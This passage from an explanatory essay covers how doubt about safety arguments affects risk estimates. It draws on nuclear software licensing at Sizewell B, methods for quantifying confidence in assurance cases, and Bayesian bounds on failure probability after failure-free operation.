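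Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often experts make mistakes. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to a statistical model, the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though such mistakes can be fatal. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%.

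None of these figures is a direct estimate of a. Most of the flawed statistics were rounding or transcription errors, which need not change a conclusion, but journals retract a paper only when someone has noticed a serious flaw. Still, the figures make it hard to defend a doubt far below one in a thousand for a single argument that nobody has checked independently.

Long arguments offer more chances for error. One analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory used about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times that bound. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument, which used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be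 here to observe anything if the Earth had been destroyed.

Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. This fits the obvious objection that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate risks. If the reported risk is 10%, a flaw could easily mean that the true risk is 5%. But a reported risk of one in a billion leaves almost no room for a lower one, so practically any risk given a flaw will be higher. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 possible flaws would be harmless and the other one would mean certain disaster. The average risk given a flaw is still one in a thousand, as in their example.

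Another objection is that some doubt always remains, so no argument could ever be good enough. They answer that a second, independent argument shrinks the doubt, because both arguments would have to be wrong. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take the reported figure of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

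### Sizewell B

British regulators faced this kind of doubt over the protection software at Sizewell B, the first UK reactor with a computerised primary safety system. Before the reactor opened, The Independent reported that government advisers feared the software was so complex that it would contain undetected design faults. *Sizewell B*, a ministerial answer to Parliament recorded in Hansard, states that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's use without an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted excellent production, independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing.

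The regulators eventually moved from a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, which allows for an error of up to a factor of ten but not for worthless evidence, such as test results from testers who could not recognise a failure.

Bishop and colleagues point out that the licensing also left open how confidence should be included in the number. At 99% confidence in 10⁻³, for example, the remaining 1% doubt would have been ten times as large as the claimed figure.

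Members of a study group later suggested a principle for confidence, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", as a counterpart to the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted it by the time Bishop and colleagues wrote. The industry's revised safety principles do require independent checks of the finished software and of the test programme, but these reduce the doubt without quantifying it.

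Something similar happened with a later reactor design, the UK EPR. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, reports that the designers responded to its concerns by claiming less reliability for the computer systems and adding a backup that uses no computer. A weaker claim doesn't protect against hidden flaws, but a backup built on different technology does, because the same flaw is less likely to affect both systems. In a later document, ONR still wanted the revised figures justified, both for each system alone and for the systems in combination.

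### Estimating the doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose estimating confidence in an assurance case (a safety case, or a similar case for another property such as security) by splitting it into claims and evidence. Assessors state their confidence in each piece, and a formula combines these judgments into an overall estimate. Like Ord and colleagues, they use the estimate to average the risk if the argument is correct with the risk if it is not.

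If every claim has to hold, the safest formula is the union bound, which adds the doubts. A maker with 1% doubt about the detector, 2% about the test episodes and 0.1% about the calculation would get a = 3.1%.

If two pieces of evidence support the same claim and fail independently, the formula multiplies the doubts. In their example, testing leaves 5% doubt that a program is free of unreachable code and an automatic analysis of the code leaves 10%, so together they leave 0.5%. They then multiply the resulting 99.5% confidence by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are independent, and get 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone supported 95%. Testing still supports 95% if the methods aren't independent, so the doubt is about 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or just under 1%.

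Another of their examples shows how one mistake can cause faults in both a system and its test. Engineers use the same specification to write the software and to derive the *test oracle*, which decides whether each test result is correct. If the specification is wrong, the software and the oracle are both likely to be wrong. With the probabilities they assume, the oracle is faulty about 6% of the time overall, but 36% of the time when the software is faulty. Faulty software therefore passes about 14% of the time, compared with 5% if the oracle is sound. (They report 33%, which does not follow from the probabilities they list.) They admit they made up the inputs, but the problem is realistic. A developer who misunderstands what counts as a catastrophe may build that misunderstanding into both the policy and the failure detector.

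The method can also give discouraging results. Bloomfield and Rushby return to Barrett and colleagues' safety case for an AI system, which claims that a dangerous function would be out of service within a week. Confidence that the developer would act in time was 48% for detecting a new kind of cyberattack, 81% for then updating the safety case, and 56% for then taking the system offline. The product is about 22%, so the doubt is about 78%.

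#### Can such numbers be trusted?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined twelve earlier methods and found implausible results for nine of them. With one method, confidence that a system was safe fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. With another, the score for overall safety dropped only from 0.80 to 0.77 when the evidence on one of 21 hazards turned strongly negative, because the good evidence on the other hazards masked the change.

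Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should check the logic first and would reject an argument with such a weak step before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies by the confidence in the list of hazards, so doubt about the list has a large effect on the result.

That deals with the arithmetic, but Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for the numbers that assessors have to supply. They warn that a precise result may attract more trust than it deserves. Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical test: an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether low confidence predicts accidents.

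Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) share some of this caution, arguing in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence. The extra effort that quantitative methods require is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, cite earlier findings that it discourages practitioners from using them.

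Adding the doubts in the combined bound at least prevents strong evidence for one assumption from masking weak evidence for another, because each doubt counts in full. A 99.9% doubt about the list of hazards would make *a* at least 99.9%. But the inputs are still judgments, so a developer should give the bound for a range of values. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.2% for *a* = 0.1%, 2.1% for *a* = 1% and 11% for *a* = 10%. If the developer can't say which value of *a* is closest, reducing δ further is hardly worth the effort.

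### How failure-free use tightens the bound

Once a policy is in use, every episode without a catastrophe is new evidence. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much this evidence helps an expert who has stated only, with confidence 1 − δ, that p is at most ε.

Suppose the policy completes n episodes without a failure. A policy with failure probability p does this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so by Bayes' theorem the expert should multiply the earlier probability of each p by (1 − p)ⁿ and rescale. The chance that the next episode fails is then

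E[p(1 − p)ⁿ] / E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

where the averages use the expert's earlier beliefs. We want the largest value that this ratio can take. It is above a number t exactly when the average of (p − t)(1 − p)ⁿ is positive, so the worst beliefs put their probability where that expression is largest. As p increases, the expression rises until

z = (1 + nt)/(n + 1)

and then falls. The largest ratio is at least ε, because the expert's statement allows p to be no lower than ε. With t at that level, z is above ε. Among values of p up to ε, the worst is therefore ε itself, and among higher values it is z. So the worst case again has two points, with probability 1 − δ at ε and δ at z, and the bound is

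t = [(1 − δ)ε(1 − ε)ⁿ + δz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − δ)(1 − ε)ⁿ + δ(1 − z)ⁿ]

Because z depends on t, a computer has to solve the two equations together. When n = 0, z is 1 and the formula gives the combined bound.

For a claim of ε = 0.0005, the results are:

| Demands without a failure | Worst z (99% confidence) | Bound (99% confidence) | Bound (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0105 | 0.1005 |
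| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0030 | 0.0268 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.00085 | 0.0042 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.00057 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00054 | 0.00089 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.00050 | 0.00054 |

A single success cuts the first bound by more than two thirds, because it rules out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails often enough to matter but could still have survived so far. When ε and δ are small and n is well below 1/ε, the bound after n failure-free episodes exceeds ε by about δ/(e(n + 1)). This is δ times the largest chance that a policy gets through n episodes without failing and then fails in the next one.

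This figure applies to a particular system after its record is known, unlike the combined bound for a test. But δ must be a belief the expert held before the n episodes, because using those episodes to arrive at δ would count the same evidence twice.

Real use can also settle some of the doubts in *a*. Suppose the maker of the insulin calculator has ε = 0.001 and a total doubt of 6%, of which 5% concerns the simulator. The bound is 6.1% for the first day. After 50 real days without an emergency, it falls to 0.15%, because a serious error in the simulator would probably have shown up by then. The patient faces the higher risk at the start, which is a reason to begin under close supervision.

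### Why the bound stops at the original claim

In the table, the bound never falls below 0.0005, however long the record. The expert has said only that p is probably no more than 0.0005, so p might be exactly 0.0005. If the expert gave lower values no probability to begin with, no number of successes makes them more likely. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this limit too pessimistic after a very long clean record.

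The expert could add a second, stronger claim, but that requires a judgment about very small probabilities, which experts make badly. The alternative is to give some probability p₀ to the system having no faults at all. In the formula, p₀ moves from the point at ε to the point at zero, where it adds nothing to the top of the fraction and p₀ to the bottom. With 99% confidence in the same claim, the bound becomes:

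| Belief in no faults, p₀ | After 50 demands | After 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00057 | 0.00050 |
| 0.1 | 0.00052 | 0.00042 |
| 0.5 | 0.00032 | 0.00019 |
| 0.9 | 0.00012 | 0.00003 |

If p₀ is above zero, enough failure-free use brings the bound as close to zero as desired, because only a perfect system can keep succeeding forever. But this can be slow, since 1,000 demands without a failure raise the belief in perfection only to 15% when p₀ = 0.1.

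*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses both kinds of belief to estimate the risk of catastrophic failure in robots. An assessor might be 80% confident that a robot will never fail catastrophically in a given unsafe state, or 90% confident that the chance is below 0.001. The method suits catastrophic failures because the available data normally contain none.

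When there is strong prior confidence that a system has no critical faults, the evidence for that confidence can matter more than failure-free testing. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use this kind of confidence to explain how regulators can certify aircraft for failure rates that no test could demonstrate. With no other information, n hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another n. With 95% prior confidence that there are no critical faults, another 10n hours without a failure become likely. But that prior already implied at least a 95% chance of avoiding failure before any testing, and the n hours raise the worst case only to about 96%.

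They also point out that on the first day regulators need only enough confidence for the first few aircraft and the first few months, rather than for a whole fleet's lifetime. Experience from that period can then support the next, so they suggest that 10,000 hours of initial testing might be adequate.

### Conditions for using a clean record

The record must contain no failures. A result of Salako and Muhammad implies that, with only one stated pair of ε and δ, a single failure raises the worst-case bound to 1, however many successes the record also contains. This is because the expert's 1 − δ probability could all have been at p = 0, which the failure rules out, and the remaining δ could be close to p = 1. To learn anything from a record with failures, the assessor has to state probabilities for at least three ranges of p.

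Predicting success on many future demands also takes a longer record. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who states only how much of that prior probability falls on values of p below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴ needs 46,861 failure-free demands for the same confidence.

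The policy must also stay the same. If the maker updates the dosing rule, the old record describes a different policy. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier finding that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count.

The episodes must represent future use. Fifty ordinary days provide little evidence about a week of flu. The episodes must also be independent, because otherwise a long run of successes may count as only one piece of evidence.

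Finally, failure-free use counts fully as evidence only if someone would notice every failure. If the patient's monitor catches only half of all emergencies, 50 days without an alarm provide at most as much evidence as 25 days with a perfect monitor. If it catches none, every policy will have a clean record, so that record can't reduce the part of a that comes from doubt about the monitor.
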